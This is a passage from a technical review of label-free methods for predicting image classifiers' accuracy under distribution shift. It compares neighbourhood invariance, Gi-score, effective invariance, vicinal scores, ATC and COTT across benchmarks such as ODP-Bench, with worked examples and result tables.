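The winning score multiplied the error on blends by an index of how tightly the network's internal features cluster by class. It required labelled training images and access to those features. Natekar and Sharma also tried a score that used ordinary augmentation. They altered training images by mirroring, zooming and changing the contrast, then estimated each copy's margin, which is its distance from the boundary between two classes.

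On the two public-leaderboard tasks, the augmentation score averaged 35.0 and the winning score 23.9. On the four private tasks, the augmentation score fell to 9.3 while the winning score was 22.9, so a team that chose between them using the public results would have picked the one that did worse on the private tasks.

One possible reason is that three of the four private tasks used networks trained on altered images, whereas the rules mention no such training for the public-leaderboard tasks. If all the networks have learned to ignore mirroring, testing them with mirrored images does little to show which is better. This cannot be the full explanation, because the augmentation score was lowest, at 1.28, on Fashion MNIST, the only private task whose networks were not trained on altered images. It is still a reason for caution when using NI to compare networks trained with similar transformations.

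### Perturbation response curves

Testing only one blending strength may miss useful differences between networks. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) therefore measured accuracy on training images altered at a range of strengths, α. They plotted accuracy A(α) against α and summarised the curve with a number inspired by the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality.

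With α rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the area under the curve up to strength t is

C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ A(α) dα

An ideal network has an accuracy of 1 at every strength, so its C(t) is simply t, and the area under that line is 1/2. The Gi-score is the shortfall of the actual network as a share of this area:

Gi = [1/2 − ∫₀¹ C(t) dt] / (1/2)

One can rearrange this as

Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − α)(1 − A(α)) dα

The Gi-score is therefore a weighted average of the network's error, with the greatest weight on errors at the lowest values of α. A score of 0 is ideal.

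Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 60% as blending increases, while another's stays at 100% until halfway and then drops to 60%. Both networks are 60% accurate at the maximum strength and 80% accurate on average, but the Gi-score is 0.133 for the first and 0.100 for the second. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs of networks that were about equally accurate on half-and-half blends but had different generalisation gaps. The network with the larger gap lost accuracy sooner.

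The Gi-score requires labelled training images, though a sample is enough. Schiff and colleagues tested several versions on the competition's 550 networks. These versions blend either images or internal features, within a class or between classes. The table compares the version that blends images within a class with Natekar and Sharma's scores. Higher values are better.

| Training data and networks | Winning score | Augmentation and margin | Gi-score |
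|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.00 | 5.73 | 0.84 |
| SVHN, NiN | 32.05 | 44.60 | 41.75 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 47.22 | 22.97 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 15.92 | 22.82 | 11.46 |
| Oxford Flowers, NiN | 43.99 | 8.67 | 42.44 |
| Oxford Pets, NiN | 12.59 | 11.97 | 16.21 |
| Fashion MNIST, VGG | 9.24 | 1.28 | 5.10 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 25.86 | 15.25 | 30.54 |
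| Average | 21.43 | 19.69 | 21.41 |

The Gi-score and the winning score had almost the same average, and each was ahead on four tasks. The Gi-score is simpler because it needs no clustering index. It also did better than the error rate for half-and-half blends alone, which averaged 17.48.

Schiff and colleagues point out that at least one version of their scores clearly beat the winning entry on five of the eight tasks. But the best version differed between tasks. For example, blending features of different classes scored 7.88 for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.84 for the version in the table. Choosing the best version for each task requires the test accuracies that the score is meant to predict.

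In another experiment, they trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with no, partial or full exposure to a transformation, such as rotation or a change of colours. They then tested the networks on randomly transformed test images, which differed from the original training data in a known way. In 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, architecture and transformation, the Gi-score was more informative than both the network's average accuracy along the curve and its accuracy on randomly transformed training images.

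This shift is much easier to handle than most real ones, because the user knows which transformation causes it. Anyone with labelled validation images could transform them in the same way and measure accuracy directly. For the Gi-score, Schiff and colleagues rescaled rotations from −90 to 90 degrees to run from 0 to 1. By the formula above, errors at −90 degrees then have the greatest weight and errors at 90 degrees have none, although the two rotations are equally large.

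### Effective invariance

Target images have no labels, so a user cannot draw an accuracy curve for them. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a score that avoids this problem by comparing a network's predictions for an image and a transformed copy. If its confidence is p for the original and pₜ for the copy, its effective invariance (EI) on that image is

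EI = √(p · pₜ) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 if it differs

The network's score is its average EI over all images. Suppose a network predicts the same class for an image and its copy, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4. The EI for this image is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. On a second image, the predictions match and both confidences are 0.8, so EI is 0.8. On a third, the network predicts different classes for the original and the copy, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, so EI is 0. The average over the three images is 0.467.

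On the same three pairs, NI would be 1, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.833. The two scores can also rank networks differently, because EI depends on confidence as well as stability. If one network keeps its prediction on 80% of images, always with confidence 0.95, its EI is 0.76 and its NI is 0.90. A network that keeps its prediction on 90% of images, with confidence 0.8, has a lower EI (0.72) but a higher NI (0.95).

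EI also shares a weakness with confidence-based estimators. Doubling all of a network's class scores raises its confidence, and thus its EI, but leaves its predictions, and therefore its NI, unchanged. Unlike NI, EI requires the top softmax value.

Deng and colleagues included confidence because a network can score better on other measures of stability by being unsure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, is low when two softmax outputs are similar, and two nearly flat outputs are similar even when their top classes differ. In two of their illustrations, a network predicts the same class for both images, with high confidence in one and low confidence in the other. EI is 0.630 for the confident network and 0.112 for the unsure one. The divergence is 0.076 for the confident network and 0.019 for the unsure one, so the unsure network appears more stable by that measure.

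They mainly rotated images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and also tried converting them to greyscale. Rotating by these angles only rearranges the pixels, whereas other angles would require interpolating new pixel values. But turning a photograph upside down changes it much more than the small shifts used for NI, so EI under rotation does not measure smoothness in a small neighbourhood.

### Correlations on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

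Deng and colleagues computed EI for 150 ImageNet networks. Of these, 100 were trained only on ImageNet, 15 were also trained on unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. For rotation, they report that EI correlates with accuracy, with Pearson's r above 0.915 and Spearman's rho above 0.875, but elsewhere in the paper they give 0.84 as the lower limit for both.

They computed r after a logit transform, log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches accuracies near 0 and 1, so their r values are not directly comparable with the R² values for NI. The transform does not affect rho, which depends only on rank order.

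Scores based on converting images to greyscale had correlations with accuracy above 0.82. The correlation was 0.940 on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 0.900 on the ordinary validation set and 0.868 on one version of ImageNetV2. Deng and colleagues suggest that ignoring colour matters more when the images differ in style. If so, the best transformation depends on the type of shift, and a user may not know the type in advance.

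They also tested two very hard datasets, ImageNet-A and heavily blurred photographs, on which 83 of the networks were less than 20% accurate. On these datasets, r was still above 0.88, but rho ranged from 0.703 to 0.858. Most of the networks trained only on ImageNet were scattered at the low end of the plot, and those trained on more data formed most of the visible line. As in Yu and colleagues' examples, a few widely separated groups can produce a high r even if the score ranks similar networks poorly.

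On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested 90 networks on the original test set, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Both coefficients were above 0.90 for rotation and above 0.83 for greyscale.

To find out which part of EI mattered, they compared it with several alternatives, including average confidence and the share of images on which the prediction stays the same. That share ranks networks exactly as NI does with a single altered copy. All the alternatives correlated with accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. On shifted data, EI correlated more strongly with accuracy than confidence or unchanged predictions alone did. Lower Jensen–Shannon divergence means greater stability, so its correlation with accuracy should be negative. Its r was −0.861 on the validation set but between −0.297 and 0.131 on the three shifted sets in that comparison, where EI's r was above 0.9.

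These results favour using confidence as well as stability, but only for large rotations. Ng and colleagues used milder transformations and ten altered copies, which give a finer measure of stability than one comparison does. Deng and colleagues did not test whether confidence still helps under those conditions.

Models trained with augmentation again fit the trend less consistently. Deng and colleagues compared 14 versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, trained with different kinds of augmentation. These versions followed the general trend on the validation set and ImageNet-R but not on ImageNet-A. Three versions trained on more data followed it on all three sets. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks designed to be insensitive to rotation may not fit the trend. If such a network gave the same output for every rotated copy of an image, its EI would be its average confidence.

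EI also tracked the accuracy of one network across different datasets. Deng and colleagues used many sets of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, and r was above 0.93 for each of three networks and above 0.90 for three more. NI had done much worse on a similar test with text, where its average τ was as low as 0.010. However, the text datasets, such as reviews of books and toys, differ in content, whereas the corrupted datasets contain the same photographs with different kinds and amounts of damage. More damage tends to make predictions both less stable and less accurate.

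### Borrowing scores from similar images

EI and average confidence score each image separately. A network may be very confident about an image it gets wrong, or unsure about one it gets right. In *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the effect of such cases by averaging each image's score with those of similar target images. They call the result the vicinal risk proxy.

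Let sⱼ be the original score of image j, such as its confidence or EI. The new score for image i is a weighted average:

vᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ depends on the network's outputs for rotated copies of both images. If the network predicts different classes for the copies, the weight is 0. If it predicts the same class, the weight is the dot product of the two softmax outputs. For the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The score for the whole dataset is the average of vᵢ.

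In one example, a network misclassifies an image with a confidence of 0.991. Four neighbours have confidences of 0.207, 0.217, 0.721 and 0.525, with weights of 0.653, 0.766, 0.815 and 0.785. The new score is the weighted average of the neighbours' confidences, 1.301 / 3.019 = 0.431.

Another network classifies the same image correctly but with a confidence of only 0.245. Its confidence is higher on the image's neighbours, so the image's new score is 0.839. Unlike confidence alone, the new score is higher for the network that classifies this image correctly.

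The neighbours are images for which the network gives similar outputs, and they need not look alike. A wolf and a husky may be close neighbours for a network that confuses the two, but not for another network. In NI, by contrast, the altered copies of an image are the same for every network. The method also requires the full softmax output, and it needs a set of target images because it cannot score one image alone.

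Liu and colleagues tested it on 140 ImageNet networks, 101 CIFAR-10 networks and 35 networks trained on iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras. The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and accuracy. Scores marked "vicinal" include the neighbours.

| Target data | EI | EI, vicinal | Average confidence | Average confidence, vicinal | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.645 | 0.692 | 0.464 | 0.503 | 0.436 |
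| ImageNet-R | 0.814 | 0.931 | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.915 |
| ObjectNet | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.777 | 0.814 | 0.860 |
| Blurred ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.867 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.501 | 0.513 | 0.990 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| iWildCam | 0.362 | 0.393 | 0.445 | 0.495 | 0.526 |

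On the first five datasets, adding neighbours raised rho by an average of 0.05 for EI and 0.04 for average confidence. ImageNet-R accounts for much of this, with gains of about 0.11 for both. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the source data, adding neighbours helped little or not at all, and it slightly lowered rho for EI. Liu and colleagues did not expect much improvement there because the networks usually behave consistently on such data.

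EI also looks weaker in the table than in the original paper. ATC ranked the networks better than EI on six of the nine datasets and about equally well on CINIC-10. EI was clearly ahead of ATC only on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and on ImageNet-A the difference-of-confidences estimator described earlier beat both, with a rho of 0.761. Even average confidence, which requires no transformations, did better than EI on CIFAR-10.1 and iWildCam. Unlike EI, however, ATC and difference of confidences need labelled source data.

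Aithal and colleagues' idea can be adapted to target images by recording the probability that the network gives, on the transformed copy, to the class it predicted for the original image. EI ranked the networks better than this score did on all nine datasets, though on ObjectNet the difference was only 0.003.

None of the scores in the table worked well on iWildCam. The sample of 35 networks is small, but the result suggests that high correlations on variants of ImageNet may not carry over to photographs from a different application.

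### Where the gain from neighbours comes from

One can rewrite the average of the new scores as a weighted average of the original ones. With n target images,

(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ sⱼ, where cⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ / Σₖ wᵢₖ)

An image therefore counts for more in the final score if it has a large share of the weight in many neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood included every image in the same predicted class, all with equal weights, every cⱼ would be 1/n. Smoothing would then leave the dataset's average score unchanged, even though it could change the scores of single images a great deal.

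Liu and colleagues tried equal weights on ImageNet-A. Rho was 0.659 for EI and 0.446 for average confidence, close to the 0.645 and 0.464 obtained without neighbours. Dot-product weights raised rho to 0.713 and 0.489, so the improvement seems to come from giving some images more weight than others.

Dot-product weights favour confident predictions, because an image's dot product with a neighbour is largest when the neighbour's output puts all its probability on the shared predicted class. Images whose rotated copies the network classifies confidently therefore carry the most weight in the neighbourhoods. This may reduce noise on difficult data, but it also makes the score depend more on softmax values.

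Random weights reduced rho for EI to 0.197, which is surprising because random positive weights should roughly preserve the average in a large dataset. The test with random weights may have changed something besides the weights, so it is weaker evidence for the dot product than the comparison with equal weights is.

The choice of transformation mattered less than the number of neighbours. On ImageNet-A, rho for EI was 0.713 with rotation, 0.686 with greyscale, 0.674 with random colour changes and 0.705 with no transformation. On ImageNet-R, the correlations improved as Liu and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from 25 to 150, though 25 already helped. Raising it brought no noticeable improvement when they compared one network's accuracy across several datasets.

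Neighbours can correct an isolated mistake only if the network behaves differently on them. In the CelebA case described earlier, suppose a network labels every blond man "not blond" with 0.95 confidence, both before and after rotation. EI is then 0.95 for each photograph. All the neighbours have the same score, so the vicinal version is also 0.95, although the network's accuracy on these photographs is zero.

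## Independent tests across 29 shifted datasets

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who proposed each score, and each team chose its own networks, datasets and measures. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators on a shared set of 1,444 trained networks and 29 target datasets. They did not enter a method of their own.

The ten estimators include NI, ATC, DoC, agreement, COT and COTT. Two others, the nuclear norm and MaNo, each reduce a network's table of softmax outputs to one number. The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features, and MDE is an energy computed from the class scores. Yu and colleagues left out estimators that require training additional models. They computed Spearman's rho for each estimator on each dataset.

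### Why mixed architectures are harder to rank

Several earlier studies compared networks within a single architecture, which can hide a weakness in a score. An architecture may raise or lower the score by a similar amount in every network that uses it, regardless of accuracy. This offset cancels out when all the networks share the same architecture.

Suppose three convolutional networks have accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70% and NI scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. Three transformers have accuracies of 62%, 67% and 72% and NI scores of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78. Rho is 1 within each architecture but only 0.2 for all six together, because every transformer has a lower NI score than every convolutional network.

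The pools in ODP-Bench differ in how much they mix architectures. The ImageNet pool has 109 public networks of many designs. Yu and colleagues trained 19 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 36 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training each architecture three times. They list 90 networks for each of four image datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, but describe training only one network for each of 30 architectures.

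The pools of networks for the other nine image datasets are less varied. Yu and colleagues used only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They trained each five times from each of three sets of pretrained weights, which gives 30 networks but only six starting points. If networks from the same starting point have similar accuracies, a score that orders the six starting points correctly but ranks the networks within each at random has an expected rho of 0.97. If the score orders the starting points wrongly, its rho can be strongly negative. A rho from one of these pools is therefore less certain than one from 30 unrelated networks. For six of the nine datasets, the reported figure is an average over three or four such pools, each with different target data.

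### The record of neighbourhood invariance

Yu and colleagues ran NI on the 27 image datasets but not on the two text datasets, because they did not consider it straightforward to generate altered copies of text. Ng and colleagues had generated such copies with four methods and obtained some of their best results on text, so the benchmark omits one of NI's strongest applications.

Yu and colleagues call an estimator effective on a dataset if its rho exceeds 0.7, and name ATC, NI, agreement and COTT as the best overall. The counts, medians and averages below are calculated from their published values for the 27 image datasets.

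| Measure | NI | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with rho above 0.7 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Datasets with rho above 0.75 | 15 | 12 | 17 | 13 |
| Datasets with negative rho | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Median rho | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average rho | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

NI has the second-highest median and the lowest average. It usually ranks the networks well but sometimes fails badly. The order of the four also depends on the threshold. NI exceeds 0.7 on fewer datasets than ATC and COTT, but it exceeds 0.75 on more datasets than either. None of the other six estimators exceeds 0.7 on more than seven of the 27 datasets.

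Averages by type of data show where NI succeeds. These are also arithmetic from the published values.

| Data | Datasets | NI | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | 8 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| New styles, backgrounds, collections or cameras | 6 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
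| WILDS images | 4 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Subpopulation shift | 3 | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.85 |

NI exceeds 0.7 on 12 of the 14 datasets for ImageNet and CIFAR networks, but on only 3 of the other 13. Ng and colleagues also did most of their work on images with ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

NI's performance differs more between familiar photographs and data such as satellite images, microscope slides and X-rays than between artificial corruptions and natural shifts. Its average rho is 0.75 on the four corruption datasets and 0.81 on the ten natural shifts for ImageNet and CIFAR networks. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that current estimators work on artificial corruptions but often fail on natural shifts.

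### Comparison with the original ImageNet results

ODP-Bench shares several target datasets with Ng and colleagues' main experiment on NI. The table gives rho for the ImageNet networks in ODP-Bench and shows whether NI or ATC ranked networks better in that experiment.

| Target data | Classes used | NI | ATC | Better in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.993 | ATC |
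| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.961 | ATC |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 0.790 | 0.933 | not tested |
| TinyImageNet-C | 200 | 0.530 | 0.617 | not tested |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 0.859 | 0.742 | NI |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 0.818 | 0.503 | NI |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 0.875 | 0.794 | ATC |
| Video frames | 30 | 0.556 | −0.095 | NI |

ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C consist of artificially corrupted photographs. On the six other sets, the two experiments disagree only about ObjectNet.

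Ng and colleagues reported Kendall's τ, which tends to be lower than rho. Their τ values for NI would correspond to a rho of about 0.95 on ImageNetV2, 0.86 on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.90 on ImageNet-R, 0.78 on ImageNet-A and 0.84 on ObjectNet if scores and accuracies followed a joint normal distribution. The ODP-Bench results are within about 0.04 of these values except on ImageNetV2, where NI did worse in ODP-Bench. This is good evidence that the original ImageNet results did not depend on how Ng and colleagues ran the experiment, although both teams used well-known public networks.

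The comparison also fits the earlier suspicion that part of NI's lead comes from fitting ATC's threshold on all 1,000 classes. ATC beats NI on all three sets with the full 1,000 classes, while NI beats ATC on four of the five sets with fewer. The threshold cannot be the only reason for NI's lead, because NI also beats ATC on sets that contain all ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as CINIC-10, where NI has a rho of 0.867 and ATC 0.706.

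NI was the best of the ten estimators on three datasets: CINIC-10, ImageNet-A and STL-10, another collection of small images. Its lead was largest on ImageNet-A, where no other estimator exceeded 0.53.

### Satellite, microscope and wildlife images

The remaining 13 image datasets are less familiar from earlier work on accuracy estimation.

| Target data | Images and shift | NI | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
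|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 60 classes, new backgrounds | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 |
| OfficeHome | 65 classes, new style | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| PACS | 7 classes, new style | 0.825 | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.636 |
| VLCS | 5 classes, another image collection | 0.699 | 0.472 | 0.777 | 0.457 |
| iWildCam | wildlife, new camera locations | 0.540 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 |
| TerraInc | 10 classes, new camera locations | 0.355 | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 |
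| FMoW | satellite images, other times and regions | 0.299 | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.955 |
| DomainNet | 345 classes, new styles | 0.235 | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.874 |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.027 | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | −0.194 | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.883 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides from another hospital | −0.513 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 |
| RxRx1 | cell images from new experimental batches | −0.538 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
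| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women | −0.786 | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 |

On RxRx1 and FMoW, ATC and COTT ranked the networks almost perfectly, so the networks' outputs contained enough information to order them, but NI did not capture it. The transformations used to make NI's altered copies may be the reason. Yu and colleagues describe the copies only as "augmented examples", and operations designed for everyday photographs may not suit other images. In fluorescent microscopy, for instance, brightness and colour can be what the experiment measures, so altering them may change or destroy the label. But unsuitable transformations may not be the whole explanation, because DoC uses no altered copies and, like NI, ranked the RxRx1 networks in roughly reverse order (rho = −0.738).

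The pattern is different on Camelyon17, a task with two classes, tumour and no tumour. NI, agreement and DoC, which score networks higher for stable, shared or confident predictions, each had a rho of about −0.5 or lower. The nuclear norm, dispersion and COT, which depend on how predictions spread over the classes, had rhos of 0.632, 0.747 and 0.796. One would expect this result if the less accurate networks put nearly every slide from the new hospital in one class. The predictions of such a network are very stable, and two such networks agree whenever they choose the same class.

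A separate comparison on Camelyon17 fits this explanation. Deng and colleagues (*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*) tested 45 networks of their own and found a rho of 0.772 for the nuclear norm, 0.111 for ATC and 0.046 for DoC. A score that measures only how evenly the predictions cover the classes reached 0.581. If both classes should be common in the target data, a user could notice this kind of collapse without labels by counting each network's predictions per class.

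No estimator exceeded 0.7 on iWildCam or TerraInc, the two datasets with new camera locations, so the difficulty there does not seem specific to NI.

### Groups with a spurious correlation

All ten estimators performed poorly on the three subpopulation datasets. DoC exceeded 0.7 on Waterbirds and dispersion exceeded it on CheXpert, but no estimator did on CelebA. The target in each dataset is a group on which earlier studies found that networks do badly: blond men in CelebA, waterbirds photographed on land in Waterbirds, and ill women in CheXpert. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimators failed because spurious correlations made the networks overconfident, as in the CelebA case described earlier.

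Each of these groups also has only one correct label, which can reverse NI's ranking in a two-class task. Suppose three networks call 10%, 30% and 45% of the altered copies of blond men's photographs "blond", each at about the same rate for every man. If the original photographs are about as hard as the copies, the networks' accuracies are about 10%, 30% and 45%. Their NI scores are about 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, so NI ranks them in reverse order. For networks with accuracies above 50%, the order would be correct.

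The sign of NI's correlation can therefore depend on whether the accuracies are above or below 50%. NI's rho of −0.786 on CheXpert would fit a pool in which most networks misclassify more than half of the ill women. Its near-zero rho on CelebA would fit a pool with accuracies on both sides of 50%.

COT and COTT fail for a different reason. They assume that class proportions stay the same, which is badly wrong here. Suppose 20% of the people in the source data are blond, and the target data contain 100 blond men. If a network labels all of them "blond" with full confidence, COT must still assign 80 "not blond" labels, so it predicts an accuracy of 20%. If another network labels only 20 of the men "blond", its predictions match the assumed proportions and COT predicts 100%. The true accuracies are 100% for the first network and 20% for the second. COT's rho on the three datasets ranged from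 −0.786 to −0.960. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that testing the two methods on such a shift may be unfair, but include them to show where they stop working.

To test whether spurious correlations cause the failures, Yu and colleagues split PACS into its seven categories and ranked the networks on one category at a time. Each category is a subpopulation with a single label but no strong spurious correlation. They used five estimators that can work with only one class in the target data. NI's rho ranged from 0.760 to 0.851, close to its 0.825 on the whole dataset. ATC's ranged from 0.737 to 0.878.

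This result shows that a single label is not enough to cause the effect. It does not show that spurious correlations are the cause, because PACS also has seven classes instead of the two in each of the three subpopulation datasets, and its categories were not selected for poor network performance. If most networks classify most images in each category correctly, greater stability should go with higher accuracy, as it does in the example above for networks over 50%. A closer test would rank the CelebA networks on blond women, who also share a single label but fit the spurious correlation instead of contradicting it.

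The results for these three datasets are also imprecise. Their pools come from only six starting points, and the CelebA group contains 180 photographs. For a network with 50% accuracy, the standard error of its measured accuracy on that group is 3.7 percentage points, so the ranking of networks with similar accuracies is uncertain. This noise could weaken a real correlation but would not produce values as extreme as COT's.

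### Does covariate shift explain NICO++?

NICO++ contains images of objects against six kinds of background, such as grass, rock and water, and each test uses two kinds absent from the training data. Nine of the ten estimators exceeded 0.7, even though this shift looks demanding. Yu and colleagues suggest that the type of shift explains the result, citing earlier work that found more covariate shift and less concept shift in NICO++ than in other datasets used to test generalisation to new domains.

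The explanation fits the earlier point that unlabelled inputs may not reveal concept shift. The ease of ranking the networks alone does not explain the result, because DomainNet has the same design, with the same two architectures and six starting points, but NI's rho was 0.235 there compared with 0.929 on NICO++.

However, NI can fail under covariate shift. Waterbirds also changes the background, and a waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so the relation between the full image and the label stays the same. Yet NI's rho was −0.194. This may be because of what the networks learned about backgrounds. In the Waterbirds source data the background is a clue to the label, whereas a network trained on several NICO++ backgrounds has less reason to use it. If a covariate shift breaks a shortcut that a network relies on, it can make the network consistently wrong.

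Camelyon17 and RxRx1 raise a similar difficulty. NI was negative on both, although a different hospital or experimental batch changes how the images look and there is no obvious reason for it to change the correct labels. Covariate shift may explain why NICO++ is easier than DomainNet, but a user could not rely on NI just because a new dataset seems to involve only covariate shift.

### Severity, pretraining and architecture

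Yu and colleagues found that NI ranked the networks less well as corruption increased across the five severity levels of ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C. This is consistent with the toy experiment on a hypersphere, in which NI became less useful farther from the source data. But the apparent size of a shift doesn't reliably predict how well NI works across datasets, since NI did well on ObjectNet and NICO++, which Yu and colleagues also regard as strong shifts. The main results for ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C use only the highest severity level, partly to save computation, so the values of 0.790 and 0.530 in the table above come from the hardest version of each test.

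A test on PACS compared three kinds of pretraining. Some networks started with weights learned from labelled images, and others with weights from MoCo, which learns by comparing unlabelled images, or CLIP, which learns to match images with text. NI, ATC and COTT ranked the networks better with MoCo than with labelled pretraining, and better still with CLIP. Agreement did best with labelled pretraining.

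Yu and colleagues suggest that MoCo and CLIP networks are better calibrated because their pretraining does not rely directly on class labels. Better calibration could help ATC and COTT, but it is a less convincing explanation for NI, which ignores confidence. Each pretraining method also supplies only ten networks for each held-out style, from two architectures with five training runs each. A score that only put the two architectures in the right order would have an expected rho of 0.76, or −0.76 if it reversed them.

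When Yu and colleagues ranked the ResNets and the ViTs separately, NI, agreement and COTT did worse on the ViTs, but ATC did not. They conclude that the performance of larger models is generally harder to predict. However, the ViT is both larger and a transformer, so this comparison cannot show whether size or architecture explains the difference. The result is still some reason to be cautious about applying NI to modern networks, many of which are large transformers.

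### Networks trained for robustness

Most networks in the benchmark come from ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the source data. Yu and colleagues also trained PACS networks with four methods meant to improve accuracy on shifted data. RSC hides the features a network relies on most, Mixup trains on blended images, SWAD searches for flat regions of the loss surface, and CORAL makes features statistically similar across domains.

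| Training method | NI | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.825 | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.636 | 0.553 |
| RSC | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.785 | 0.595 |
| Mixup | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.854 | 0.831 | 0.620 |
| SWAD | 0.778 | 0.698 | 0.856 | 0.704 | 0.569 |
| CORAL | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.885 | 0.770 | 0.569 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that estimators do slightly better on networks trained with these methods, perhaps because the methods narrow the gap between source and target accuracy. But NI, agreement and the nuclear norm did worse in all four cases. Much of the increase in the averages came from COT and COTT, which improved under every method, and from MaNo, which rose from 0.489 to 0.788 under RSC.

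The averages also include MDE with a minus sign. MDE tends to fall as accuracy rises, so a strong relationship lowers the average. Without MDE, the average is 0.696 for ordinary training, 0.741 for RSC, 0.765 for Mixup and 0.702 for both SWAD and CORAL, which therefore improve on ordinary training by only 0.006.

NI may be less helpful for networks trained for robustness than the main results suggest. The falls range from 0.027 to 0.097, but Yu and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to say which of the four methods matters most. Ng and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their ImageNet networks, where NI did worst at ranking the group trained with augmentation or other robustness measures.

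### How other comparisons change the ranking

The estimators rank differently in studies with other networks. Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores based on network outputs; NI was not among them. Their ImageNet pool included 180 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 90 models without such training that classify images by matching them with text. The table gives rho for two estimators that both teams tested.

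| Target data | Nuclear norm, ODP-Bench | Nuclear norm, Deng and colleagues | ATC, ODP-Bench | ATC, Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.260 | 0.939 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.325 | 0.942 | 0.742 | 0.950 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.135 | 0.839 | 0.503 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.526 | 0.879 | 0.717 | 0.992 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.318 | 0.727 | 0.706 | 0.949 |

The nuclear norm looks almost useless on the ImageNet sets in ODP-Bench but works well with the networks used by Deng and colleagues. ATC also does better with those networks on every set except ImageNetV2, where it was already nearly perfect. On the two sets of small images it scores 0.992 and 0.949 with them, compared with NI's 0.766 and 0.867 in ODP-Bench. NI's lead over ATC on these two sets may therefore depend on which networks are tested, but settling this would require running NI on the networks Deng and colleagues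 used.

ATC's standing also changes when methods are compared by their estimated accuracies rather than by rankings. In Liu and colleagues' tests of *ALSA*, ATC was off by only 1.27 points on CIFAR-10.1, but on two subpopulation shifts of Amazon reviews it was off by 5.90 and 5.82 points, more than any other method listed, including plain average confidence.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use an outside model, CLIP, to help estimate a network's accuracy. Their method, FRAP, combines the network's softmax outputs with CLIP's and measures how well the network matches the combination. In principle, this could expose stable mistakes that no test of the network alone would reveal, provided that CLIP does not make the same mistakes. Over 18 sets of image shifts, FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with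 6.72 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, FRAP's error was 7.32, higher than COTT's. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside model's outputs with random ones, the error rose only to 8.10, so using CLIP's outputs reduced the error by about 1.6 points. They did not include NI in their main comparison.

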